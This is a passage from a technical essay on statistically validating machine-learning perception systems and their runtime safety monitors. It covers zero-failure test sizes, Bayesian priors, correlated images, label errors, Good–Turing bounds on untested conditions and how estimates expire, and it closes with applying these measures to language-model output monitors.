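$$n\ge\left(\frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma+z_\beta\,\sigma_0}{p_0-p}\right)^2$$

With $p_0=0.001$ and both risks at 5%, this gives about 31,500 cases. The good system would fail about 16 of them and the bad one about 32, so a pass mark of about 22 failures separates the two.

A zero-failure test of the same limit needs only 2,995 cases and protects the public as well as the longer test does. But a system with a true failure rate of 0.0005, half the limit, would pass it only 22% of the time.

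### The limits of testing

These numbers become impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. In Wiesbrock's railway example, a train may miss at most one in 100 million people on the track. Showing this would take about 300 million independent cases without a failure. Wiesbrock also wants the limit shown separately for people with light and dark skin.

Butler and Finelli made the classic version of this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must not exceed $10^{-9}$. A system that just meets this requirement would run for about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.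 If the system processes ten inputs per second, the same requirement allows it to fail on fewer than 3 in $10^{15}$ inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at the target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

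Faster testing helps only systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input per month and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls to 16 days. A flight controller or a car's camera receives many inputs per second. Someone also has to check whether each output was right.

Another approach is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini show data from a command and control system in which the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, so later repairs improve the system less and less. When Butler and Finelli extrapolated such trends for six programs, finding just the last fault that needed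 repair would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, in which case the earlier test results no longer describe the system.

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, recommends statistical testing of software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

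The argument concerns failure rates of whole systems, and a perception component may not need such a low rate. In the earlier taxiing example, a network that missed 10% of images could still meet a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 operations, and an engineer can measure a 10% miss rate with a few hundred images. But that calculation assumed that the network misses each image of a sign independently. To test this assumption directly, an engineer would have to count missed signs over whole approaches, and the network would have to complete about 15,000 approaches without missing a sign to support the limit.

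### Starting from prior knowledge

A Bayesian analysis can combine test results with what engineers already believe about the system. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what happens when they believe almost nothing. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

The system then has only an even chance of running for as long again as it has already run. A test would have to last $10^9$ hours to give an even chance of surviving another $10^9$ hours, which is no better than the classical result.

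Stronger prior beliefs about a system's reliability reduce the testing needed, but they have to be justified, and success in earlier projects justifies them only to a limited extent. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of $n$ comparable projects, and the engineers had no prior opinion of the method, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, there is still about an 8% chance that the next system falls short. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that an assessor who wants to claim, after a thousand hours of failure-free testing, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure must have almost believed that before testing began.

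Zhao and colleagues reply that an assessor need not describe every belief in detail. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, takes one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend and finds the least favourable probability distribution consistent with them. Suppose the assessor is confident to a degree $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$, and wants to claim that it is at most a less demanding limit $p$. After $n$ independent cases without a failure, the lowest confidence consistent with that belief is

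$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The worst case puts the good systems at $\epsilon$ and all the others just above $p$, where they are hardest to detect. With $\theta=0.9$, $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and $p=10^{-4}$, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after about 8,300 cases, compared with 29,956 for the classical test. The assessor needs fewer cases because the test only has to raise the confidence from 90% to 95%. With $\theta=0.5$, the assessor needs about 32,700 cases, more than the classical test.

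Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simulation, or from verifying a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning. Dong and colleagues intend their cell-by-cell estimates to supply such prior knowledge too. An assessor who uses those estimates also relies on every assumption behind them.

A single error can undo much of the confidence gained from a long run of correct decisions. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor whose assessor starts out 90% confident that it errs on at most about one decision in $10^{10}$. Whether the records distinguish false alarms from misses matters only if the monitor errs during the test. Suppose it makes one error after about $9\times10^{11}$ correct decisions. If the assessor knows which kind of error it was, and assumes that each kind has a probability of at least $10^{-15}$, the monitor needs about $10^{13}$ further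 correct decisions to restore 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as a calculation that only counts errors would give.

Suppose a monitor has made an error, and the assessor cannot rule out that good monitors never make one of the two kinds of error, misses or false alarms. In the worst case, the error is of that kind and proves that the monitor is bad, so no amount of further testing restores confidence in it. The assumption is extreme, but it shows that a calculation meant to be cautious can be too optimistic if it counts errors without separating them by type. Engineers need to know the types anyway, because misses add to RH and false alarms add to AC.

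### Eight accidents in a simulator

Guerin and colleagues' published figures for the braking car imply about eight accidents in 53 runs, of which the monitor prevented four. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share prevented is 16% to 84%, so the monitor might prevent few accidents or most of them.

RH is based on four accidents in 53 runs, which gives an interval from 0.02 to 0.18. For AC, the published average of 0.80 is enough to bound the margin of error. Each run lost between none and all of its driving time to the monitor, and values between 0 and 1 that average 0.80 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.40, so the margin is at most about ±0.11. The experiment measured the loss of driving time far more precisely than the safety benefit.

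To estimate the share of accidents prevented to within ten percentage points, the researchers would need about 96 accidents, which would take about 640 runs at the same accident rate. All these figures assume that the runs are independent draws from some population of camera faults. The real uncertainty is larger, because the runs repeat one scenario with faults that the researchers chose, many of them at several strengths.

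### Five monitors for one detector

Of the five monitors compared in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, one uses the paper's own fuzzy rules, three use standard classifiers, and one guesses at random. When every missed object counts as an error, the paper reports the SG, RH and AC below, to which the last column adds the sum of SG and RH:

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | SG + RH |
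|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2018 | 0.1942 | 0.2357 | 0.3960 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.1846 | 0.2902 | 0.2082 | 0.4748 |
| Decision tree | 0.1934 | 0.2209 | 0.2064 | 0.4143 |
| Neural network | 0.0327 | 0.4422 | 0.0497 | 0.4749 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.0175 | 0.3968 | 0.0145 | 0.4143 |

When only dangerous misses of a stopped car count, the results are:

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | SG + RH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
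| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.4311 | 0.0038 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.3906 | 0.0057 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.3956 | 0.0049 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.7686 | 0.0057 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0320 | 0.0050 |

The last column should be constant within each table, because the detector and the set of images are the same. Sampling noise cannot explain the differences, since the detector makes the same errors whichever monitor is used.

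The cause may be different subsets, a miscopied figure, division by different totals, or a change in the detector's settings between runs. To the decimals given, the figures for the four trained monitors all fit 1,088 errors and 13 dangerous misses if the totals are 2,626 images for the decision tree and the fuzzy rules and 2,291 for the other two. The full validation set has 2,626 images, and about 87% of them, or roughly 2,291, lie inside the domain. But the random monitor's figures fit 1,040 errors and 10 dangerous misses out of 2,626, so different totals cannot be the whole explanation, and the tables alone are not enough to determine the cause.

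The second table is also based on very few events. Multiplying its last column by 2,285, which is 87% of the validation set, gives between 9 and 13 dangerous misses. If there were 13, the decision tree caught 3 of them and naive Bayes caught 5. The exact intervals for the share caught are 5% to 54% for the decision tree and 14% to 68% for naive Bayes, which is too much overlap to rank the two monitors.

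The neural network caught 11 of the 13 dangerous misses, but it rejected about 77% of all images. A monitor that rejected 77% of images at random would catch at least 11 about two times in five. The fuzzy rules rejected only 3.2% of the images and caught none of the misses, with an interval from 0% to 25%. Random rejection at that rate would also catch none about two thirds of the time. These results can't establish whether either monitor recognises dangerous misses better than random rejection would.

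### Images that resemble one another

Every interval so far is calculated as if each image were a separate piece of evidence. A camera that takes ten pictures per second records 29,956 images in about 50 minutes. If the detector makes no errors on them, the zero-failure formula supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, even if the car spent the whole time on one sunny road.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe why failures cluster. The inputs that cause a program to fail often lie close together, and a system that enters such a region tends to stay there for a while, as when a car drives through fog. A failure can also make the next one more likely by corrupting the program's internal state.

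Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect. If the images come in groups of $m$, and the scores of two images in the same group have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images that would be equally informative.

The drone experiment used 420 images, six versions of each of 70 photographs. If the correlation between versions of a photograph is 0.5, the design effect is $1+5\times0.5=3.5$, and the 420 images give the same precision as 120 independent ones. The margin of error on a rate of 20% is then ±7 percentage points, instead of the ±4 that 420 independent images would give. In the worst case, where all six versions of a photograph receive the same score, the set gives the same precision as 70 independent images.

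Correlation between frames reduces the effective sample size far more when videos are long. The 53 runs of the braking car contain 11,660 frames. With a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 22.9, so the frames are equivalent to about 509 independent ones. Recording the same runs at a hundred times the frame rate would raise this only to about 530, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of runs divided by the correlation. Increasing it much further would require more runs.

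An engineer can avoid estimating $\rho$ by calculating one average per drive and treating the drives as the sample. If the drives are independent and of equal length, the usual margin of error applies to those averages. The same method works for comparing two monitors, using the average difference between them on each drive.

Clustering also weakens the Bayesian argument. Salako and Muhammad replaced the assumption of independent decisions with a model in which each outcome may depend on the previous one. As failure-free decisions accumulated, the assessor's worst-case confidence rose at first but eventually fell towards zero, unless the assessor was certain that the outcomes were independent. One would expect a very long run without failures from an excellent system, but also from a mediocre one tested only in easy conditions.

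### When labels are wrong more often than the system

Suppose a detector fails on 1 in 10,000 images, and annotators wrongly mark its output as a failure on 1 in 1,000. A set of 30,000 images would then contain about 3 real failures and 30 false ones. Even a perfect detector would have practically no chance of passing the zero-failure test, and labelling more images at the same error rate would not help.

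Labels can also hide failures, as when the annotator and the detector overlook the same pedestrian. Let $r$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of failures that the labels hide and $e$ the share of correct outputs that they wrongly mark as failures. The recorded rate is

$$r_{\text{rec}}=r(1-s)+(1-r)e$$

An engineer who knew $s$ and $e$ could solve this for $r$. But if a careful check of 1,000 correct outputs finds one false failure, the 95% interval for $e$ runs from about 0.00003 to 0.0056. That uncertainty is far larger than a true failure rate of 0.0001.

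Label errors in published test sets are far more common than this. At the 3.3% average from the 2021 study, a set of 29,956 images would contain about 990 wrong labels. Not all of them would change whether an output counts as a failure, but a few that did would be enough to distort the estimate.

False failures take fairly little work to remove, because people only need to recheck the few cases recorded as failures. Rechecking just those cases can only lower the estimated failure rate, because hidden failures are among the thousands of cases recorded as correct. To find hidden failures, people have to recheck a random sample of the apparent successes, and the zero-failure bound applies to that sample too. If they recheck 300 and find no hidden failures, up to 1% of the apparent successes could still be failures, even if the full set contains 30,000 images.

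Salako and Muhammad point out that if a runtime monitor brakes and the car stays safe, this does not show that braking was necessary. To label the decision, someone has to reconstruct what the car and the other road users would have done without the intervention, and the label depends on the model used for the reconstruction. Salako and Muhammad's confidence bounds do not account for uncertainty in the labels.

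## Testing representativeness and bounding what the set leaves out

A margin of error applies to the population the images came from, which may differ from what the system encounters on the road. An engineer with some operating records can test for a mismatch, starting with the easiest checks.

### Comparing the set with operation

Fleet logs often record the time, place, speed and weather of each drive. The engineer can compare each condition's share of the set with its share of the logs without labelling pedestrians in the logs. If fog makes up 10% of 1,000 images but 2% of a long log, chance cannot explain the gap, and the engineer has to reweight the images. If every share matches, the set has the right amount of each recorded condition, but not necessarily of each combination of conditions.

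A set that matches the share of each condition may still misrepresent how often conditions occur together. In the earlier example, fog and darkness could coincide anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time without changing the share of either, so the set could contain far too few dark, foggy images.

Christensen and colleagues consider such relations between conditions much harder to define in advance than the range of each condition. There are also many more relations to compare, since ten yes-or-no conditions have only ten shares but 45 pairs and 1,024 full combinations, which is more than a set of 1,000 images can contain. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes a tool that sorts recorded drives into classes by their combination of conditions, counts the drives in each class and lists the classes that never occurred. A class that appears in the logs but not in the set is a definite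 gap, while a class missing from both may be impossible or just rare.

The next check does not need a list of conditions. The engineer mixes equal numbers of evaluation and operational images, trains a classifier on half of them to tell the two sources apart, and tests it on the other half. If both sources have the same distribution, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. Let $V$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of images. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of

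$$A=\frac{1+V}{2}$$

and the selection bias of any score between 0 and 1 is at most $V=2A-1$. If the best possible accuracy were 51%, the bias could not exceed 0.02. But a trained classifier may fall short of the best possible one, so an accuracy near 50% does not guarantee a small bias.

The check is also poor at detecting small gaps. Suppose 2% of operational images show snow and the set contains none. A classifier that recognises snow perfectly can identify those 2% as operational but has to guess at the rest, so its accuracy is only 51%. With 1,000 test images, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, which would hide the gap. Reducing it to 0.5 points would take about 10,000 images.

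A classifier that does well, however, may be relying on a harmless difference, such as how the two sources compress images. To find out, the engineer has to look at the images it classified most confidently. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) also point out in *Blind-Spot Mass* that tests for a shift between datasets can correctly find no shift even when rare conditions have too few examples.

Holding out whole sites or periods shows how well results carry over to new ones. The engineer estimates RH from all towns but one and checks the estimate against the remaining town, then repeats this for each town. If one town differs by far more than the margin of error, that margin is too narrow for predicting results in a new place. Even if the towns agree fairly well, some new ones will be worse. If the engineer has tested nine towns and picks a tenth in the same way, the tenth has a one in ten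 chance of having the highest error rate. If all nine are on the coast, their agreement is no evidence about a town in the mountains.

Finally, people can label a small random sample of operational images. This takes the most work per image, but it is the only one of these checks that measures errors in operation. The fog example in the section on reweighting had an estimated RH of 0.0138, so 300 random images should contain about four undetected errors. If the estimate were right, twelve or more would occur in only about one in a thousand such samples, so finding twelve would mean the estimate was almost certainly wrong, although we could not tell why from the count alone. Finding four would be consistent with the estimate, but the 95% interval would run from 0.4% to 3.4%, so RH could still be more than twice as high.

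### A bound for missing conditions

If a share $e$ of operation is absent from the set, the true RH is $(1-e)$ times the hazard in the conditions that are present plus $e$ times the hazard in those that are not. Nobody has measured the second hazard, but if scores lie between 0 and 1 it cannot exceed 1. Apart from the errors in the estimate itself,

$$RH\le(1-e)\,\widehat{RH}+e$$

With an estimate of 0.0138 and $e=2\%$, the bound is 0.0135 + 0.02, or about 0.034. Most of the bound comes from the absent share. Halving the hazard in the tested conditions would lower the bound to 0.027, while halving the absent share would lower it to 0.024.

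The same reasoning gives an upper bound of 0.072 for AC, compared with the estimate of 0.053. For SG, the cautious figure is the lower bound. If the monitor catches nothing in the missing conditions, SG falls only from 0.0158 to 0.0155. This bound assumes that the monitor cannot reduce safety. If a needless stop can cause a crash, SG in the missing conditions can be negative.

### Estimating the missing share

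An engineer can estimate $e$, the missing share, from a random sample by counting the kinds of case that appear only once. Suppose the engineer sorts 1,000 random images into kinds, such as "cyclist on a wet road at night", and 40 kinds have exactly one image each. The Good–Turing estimate of $e$ is 40/1,000, or 4%, which raises the bound on RH to 0.053. *STADS* (2018) applies the same method to software testing.

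Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why it works. Set aside each image in turn and ask whether its kind appears among the other 999. The answer is no for exactly those 40 images, so 4% of the time, 999 images failed to include the kind of one more. In symbols, if kind $j$ makes up a share $p_j$ of operation and $f_1$ kinds appear once among $n$ images, then

$$E\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}\;\ge\;\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n}=E[\text{missing share}]$$

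The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) shows this with an artificial population of 20 software defects. Samples of 100 user encounters included all 20 defects about 89% of the time, so almost nothing was missing, but the estimate still averaged about 0.006.

A single estimate can also be too low. Its mean squared error is below $1/n$, but for 1,000 images this only guarantees that the typical error is below 0.032, which doesn't help much when the estimate is 0.04. The usual error is smaller, though *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) warns that estimates from small samples can be fragile. With 20 images and one kind seen once, the estimate is 5%, but it would be zero if that kind had appeared twice.

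The method also works for kinds with little evidence. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes Good and Turing's estimates of the combined probability of kinds that appear any given number of times. If 15 kinds appear twice among the 1,000 images, the kinds that appear once make up about 2 × 15/1,000, or 3%, of operation. With the missing 4%, kinds with at most one image make up about 7% of operation.

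**The draws have to be random.** If a combinatorial set contains each kind exactly once, the estimate is 100%. In a video, each kind fills many consecutive frames, so the estimate is close to zero however short the drive. A related calculation that counts whole drives instead of frames works better. If 10 kinds each appeared on only one of 50 independent drives, the next drive should add about 10/50, or 0.2, new kinds on average.

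Random drawing also limits what can be missing. If snow makes up 2% of operation, the chance that 1,000 independent images contain none is about two in a billion, so a set of that size without snow probably wasn't drawn at random. If the kinds of image missing from a random sample of that size together make up 2% of operation, they must be many rare kinds rather than one common kind.

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, bound the most common unseen kind instead of the total. If there are $M$ possible kinds and each is present or absent in each of $n$ samples, then with confidence $1-\alpha$ no unseen kind has a frequency above about

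$$\frac{\ln(M/\alpha)}{n}$$

For 100 kinds, 1,000 images and 95% confidence, this is 0.76%. The formula requires a known number of kinds. Colombi and colleagues prove that when that number could be unlimited, no useful bound can depend on the sample size alone, and they give bounds that use the observed counts.

### What counts as a kind

The estimate of how much the set leaves out can be almost anything between 0% and 100%, depending on how finely the engineer divides the cases into kinds. It is 0% if the only kinds are day and night and the set includes both, and near 100% if two images count as the same kind only when every pixel matches.

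Pal and colleagues show the effect with motion sensors worn by two people. They cut the recordings into 1,533 five-second windows and sorted them into 14 activities, then into 44 combinations of activity and sensor tilt, then into 78 combinations that also included movement intensity. Each refinement raised the share of the data in categories with too few examples. In a separate test on 275 hospital admissions, about 95% of the data belonged to diagnoses that appeared fewer than five times.

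Pal and colleagues calculated these figures from each kind's frequency in the sample, although they present their method as an application of Good–Turing estimation. This calculation gives any unseen kind a frequency of zero, so the estimated missing share is always zero. Successive windows also overlap by half, so they are not independent draws, and data from two people do not show how much a third might differ.

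The estimate helps bound RH only if results for a kind carry over to new cases of that kind. A coarse division makes $e$ small by treating a child behind a parked van and an adult on an empty crossing as the same kind. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists as an open research question how to estimate the number of kinds of object missing from training data.

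### Deciding when to stop testing scenarios

Scenario-based testing divides driving into types of situation, such as a car cutting in, and tests examples of each. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) examines how many recorded scenarios are needed to include every type at least once. The researchers used a neural network to group three-second recordings of German motorway traffic into categories. They then added a hypothetical category with a chosen frequency and simulated random draws until every category had appeared.

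When a new category made up 0.1% of scenarios, they needed 3,853 draws to see every category with 95% certainty if there were 64 known categories, 29,986 if there were 128 and 35,773 if there were 253. Seeing the new category alone would take only 2,995 draws. The extra draws are needed because some known categories are even rarer. Seeing a category with one of the 9,841 training scenarios would take about 29,500 draws, close to the total for 128 categories.

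The network assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, so it would misfile a new kind of manoeuvre without anyone noticing. The researchers also balanced the data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common, which they are not on a motorway. The counts therefore illustrate the method more than they estimate how much driving is enough.

Observing every type of scenario is not enough to estimate a failure rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that the estimate also requires the failure rate within each type and how often each type occurs. Good–Turing estimates are also limited when a program generates the tests, because they then predict how often the program will produce something new, not how often something new will occur on the road.

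An engineer who recalculates the estimate after every drive and stops as soon as it falls below 2% will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an upper bound on the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid however often the tester checks it, and it does not count new conditions that the system handles correctly.

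The method works like a gambler betting, for each candidate probability $u$, that new kinds of failure are rarer than $u$. A test that reveals a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by $1+\lambda(u-1)$, and any other test multiplies it by $1+\lambda u$, where $\lambda$ sets the stake. If the true probability of a new kind of failure is at least $u$, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the money by 20. If the money does grow that much, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the true probability is below $u$. For $u=1\%$ and $\lambda=1$, this takes 302 tests without a new kind of failure, about as many as the zero-failure formula requires. Li and colleagues spread the money over many stakes and starting times because the probability of a new kind of failure falls as testing continues.

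The bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound designed for a single look at the data when both were applied to records of software-writing AI agents. The basic version requires test tasks to be independent and drawn from the same distribution as tasks in use, and an extension allows a known difference between the two distributions. Testers can define a new kind of failure in several ways, for example as one that the existing fixes would not prevent. But if the fix is to retrain the model, the earlier test results are for the old model rather than the retrained one.

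### The worst case over groups and mixes

An engineer who doubts the assumed mix of conditions can calculate the worst RH over a range of mixes. The National Academies propose benchmarks of this form, in which a system must keep its risk below a limit for every distribution in a given range.

Suppose fog makes up between 1% and 5% of operation and rain between 10% and 20%, and the rates of undetected errors are 20% in fog, 4% in rain and 1% otherwise. The worst case gives the most dangerous conditions their largest shares:

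$$0.05\times0.20+0.20\times0.04+0.75\times0.01=0.0255$$

The engineer's best guess of 2% fog and 15% rain gives 0.0183.

A cruder bound requires no list of conditions. If a group of cases makes up at least a share $a$ of operation, its RH is at most $RH/a$, because the group cannot contain more undetected errors than operation as a whole. With an overall RH of 0.0138, any group that makes up a tenth of operation has an RH of at most 0.138. For a group that makes up 1%, the formula gives a value above 1, so it does not limit the group's RH.

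The engineer can tighten the bound by assuming that errors are spread evenly within daylight and within fog. In the original fog example, the worst tenth of operation then consists of all the fog and some daylight, and its RH is (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.01)/0.10, or 0.048. The reduction from 0.138 depends entirely on that assumption. If all the undetected errors in daylight involve children, the error rate in daylight scenes with children will be higher than the daylight average.

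The crude bound also applies when the engineer has assumed the wrong mix of situations. If no situation is more than three times as common in operation as the engineer assumed, RH is at most three times the estimate. Situations missing from the set violate this assumption however rare they are, so they still need their own term. Designing for the worst case also has a drawback, since the National Academies warn that a model made robust to every distribution may be extremely conservative and perform poorly.

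### Restricting operation to what was tested

Engineers can keep the system out of untested conditions instead of accounting for them. A domain monitor compares sensor readings with the stated limits and stops the system or hands over control when a reading falls outside those limits.

If the monitor recognises a share $d$ of the missing conditions, the bound on RH becomes

$$RH\le(1-e)\,\widehat{RH}+e(1-d)$$

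For $e=2\%$ and $d=90\%$, this bound is 0.0155 instead of 0.034. The monitor rejects 1.8% of operation because the conditions are untested. If it also wrongly rejects 1% of tested conditions, it adds at most 0.028 to AC. The bound assumes that stopping or handing over is safe, which may not be true for a car on a motorway or an aircraft close to the ground.

Measuring $d$ is difficult. Engineers can collect snow images and count how many the monitor rejects, but they cannot do this for conditions nobody has thought of. For example, a monitor that checks temperature and visibility will not detect a new kind of electric scooter.

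The runway monitor that checked position and attitude had both problems. It had an AC of 0.159, yet the network was wrong almost as often on the images the monitor kept as on the full set. When Dario and colleagues added fog, blur and noise to the images, the position and attitude readings stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the degradation. An image-based monitor can detect some of it, but adds false alarms.

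Separate limits on each sensor reading can also allow untested combinations. Suppose engineers test a car at up to 100 km/h in clear weather and up to 50 km/h in fog. A monitor with one limit for speed and one for visibility will allow 100 km/h in fog. Christensen and colleagues warn that even the tightest convex boundary around the recorded conditions can enclose regions outside the true domain. Their method follows the records more closely, but it cannot check a condition that no sensor measures.

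### When an estimate expires

A new version of the controller, the model that drives the car, changes which errors occur and therefore what share of them the monitor can catch. Engineers can't rely on testing a simple monitor thoroughly once and then multiplying the share of hazards it missed by each new controller's hazard rate.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested the shortcut in the CARLA simulator. They saved a neural network that drives a car at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed each drive with a monitor that used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake. The table compares the second and fifth versions:

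| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Share prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, further training made the controller 26% safer by itself but the monitored car 18% more dangerous. The controller had mostly learned to avoid situations that the monitor already handled. The published rate of crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from about 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre, while the rate of those it could not prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20.

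Averaged over the study's four traffic conditions, the fifth version crashed 0.174 times per kilometre with the monitor. An estimate that assumed the monitor prevented the same share of crashes as it did with the second version would have been 0.107, or 39% too low.

These cars were far worse than any on public roads, and the monitor braked only in the last two seconds before a crash, so it could not cause accidents through false alarms. The result shows that engineers cannot rule out such reversals without testing, so Terrosi and colleagues recommend assessing the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned component. They do not claim that such reversals are common.

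Other changes affect different parts of an estimate. After changing the model, engineers can run the new version on the old labelled images, provided nobody used those images to train or choose it. A new site changes how often each condition occurs, and its road signs or buildings may also change the error rate within each condition. A new camera changes the images, so the old ones may no longer be a fair test. A new season changes how often each condition occurs and can add a condition that was missing, such as snow.

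Road tests expire in a similar way. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard ISO 21448 sets a distance that a vehicle must cover without hazardous behaviour. For a limit of one such event per million kilometres and a 5% chance that a vehicle exactly at that limit passes the test, the distance is about three million kilometres. If hazardous behaviour occurs before the vehicle has covered that distance and is severe enough, engineers have to modify the system and start a new test.

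### Updating the estimate from the field

Some of the evidence will arrive only after release. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if very many rare conditions expose a weakness, finding enough of them before release may be economically infeasible, even if all the evidence from fixing known hazards suggests that the system is safe enough to release. It therefore argues that monitoring in the field is essential.

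The shares of conditions are the easiest part to update. Suppose the 2% share for fog came from 20 foggy frames among 1,000, and 500 new random frames contain another 20. Pooling the two samples raises the share to 2.7% and the estimated RH from 0.0138 to 0.0151. But if the old frames came from summer and the new ones from winter, the pooled share depends on how many frames the engineer took from each season. If the car drives equally in both seasons, the share should be 3%, the average of 2% and 4%, which gives an RH of 0.0157.

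*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) pools operational data from several autonomous vehicles because one vehicle collects little data in a new environment. The method repeatedly updates the estimated distribution of conditions and the distribution of tests, so that testing concentrates where it can most reduce accident risk. Vehicles in other towns may meet a different mix of conditions, so their data are more useful for finding new conditions than for estimating how common each condition is locally.

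Estimating error rates requires new labels. Alarms and incident reports are not enough for RH, which counts errors that the monitor accepted, so people have to label a random sample that includes uneventful frames. If they label 100 independent frames a week and the company replaces the model every eight weeks, each version gets 800 labels in service. Even if those labels reveal no undetected errors, the upper limit on RH is about 0.0037. Earlier versions can supply a prior for a conservative Bayesian analysis, but the simulated cars are a reason to keep it weak.

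Random field images also reduce the missing share. If 10,000 of them contain 60 kinds that appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate of that share is 0.6%, and with an estimated RH of 0.0138 the bound is about 0.020. About three of the next 500 images should then be of kinds not seen before. If twelve are, conditions have probably changed, and the engineer needs new estimates of both the shares and the error rates.

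## Estimates for language models in open-ended use

A general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no stated limits comparable to the limits on an aircraft's approach angles. People can ask it about anything in any wording, so the domain $D$ is roughly all the text someone might type, and any files and tools the model can access.

The input distribution also shifts more easily for a language model than for a car. Users reword a request after a refusal, so the next input depends on how the model and its monitor handled the last one. New tools and world events change what people ask for.

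The ideal function $f^*$ is also harder to define. A person can outline the runway in an image, but a request for advice has many acceptable answers. Researchers therefore often use another language model to judge each answer, so the labels contain that model's errors.

### Seven datasets in place of a domain

Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs*, applied SG, RH and AC to monitors that check a language model's text while the model is writing it. They tested eight monitors on eight models. Some measure how uncertain the model is about each word, one asks a second language model whether the text is acceptable, and one checks whether the model's internal values stay within a familiar range.

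They write the three measures as integrals over the model's "entire operational domain", then compute them on seven public datasets. Three contain general-knowledge questions, two contain programming tasks, one contains texts to translate, and one contains openings for the model to continue. An answer counts as safe if it is true, a program if it passes its tests, a translation if it is close enough to a reference, and a continuation if it is not toxic. These tasks are not a sample of what users ask, so the results apply only to the datasets and do not estimate the integrals.

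The continuation dataset consists of 1,200 toxic and 1,200 non-toxic prompts. For LLaMA, an open model from Meta, SG and RH on this set add up to 0.43, so 43% of the continuations were toxic. The published total does not separate the two kinds of prompt, so it is consistent with very different rates of toxic text in operation. Suppose that only 1% of prompts in operation are toxic. If all the toxic continuations in the dataset came from toxic prompts, the rate on those prompts was 86%, and the rate in operation would be 0.0086. If both kinds of prompt led to toxic text equally often, the rate in operation would be 0.43, which is fifty times higher.

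The labels are also uncertain. A version of GPT-3, fine-tuned for the purpose, judged whether answers to the general-knowledge questions were true. On one set of 3,610 questions, it rejected 25% of LLaMA's answers and 77% of those from Alpaca, a model fine-tuned from LLaMA. We can't tell from these rates alone whether Alpaca's answers were much worse or the judge reacted to their style.

### Availability costs above 1

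AC cannot exceed 1 when returns are 0 and 1. On those 3,610 questions, the monitor that checks internal values has an AC of 1.39 for LLaMA and 1.53 for its successor, LLaMA2. These values exceed 1 because a false alarm is scored as a mission return of −2, while running without a monitor has a return of 0.

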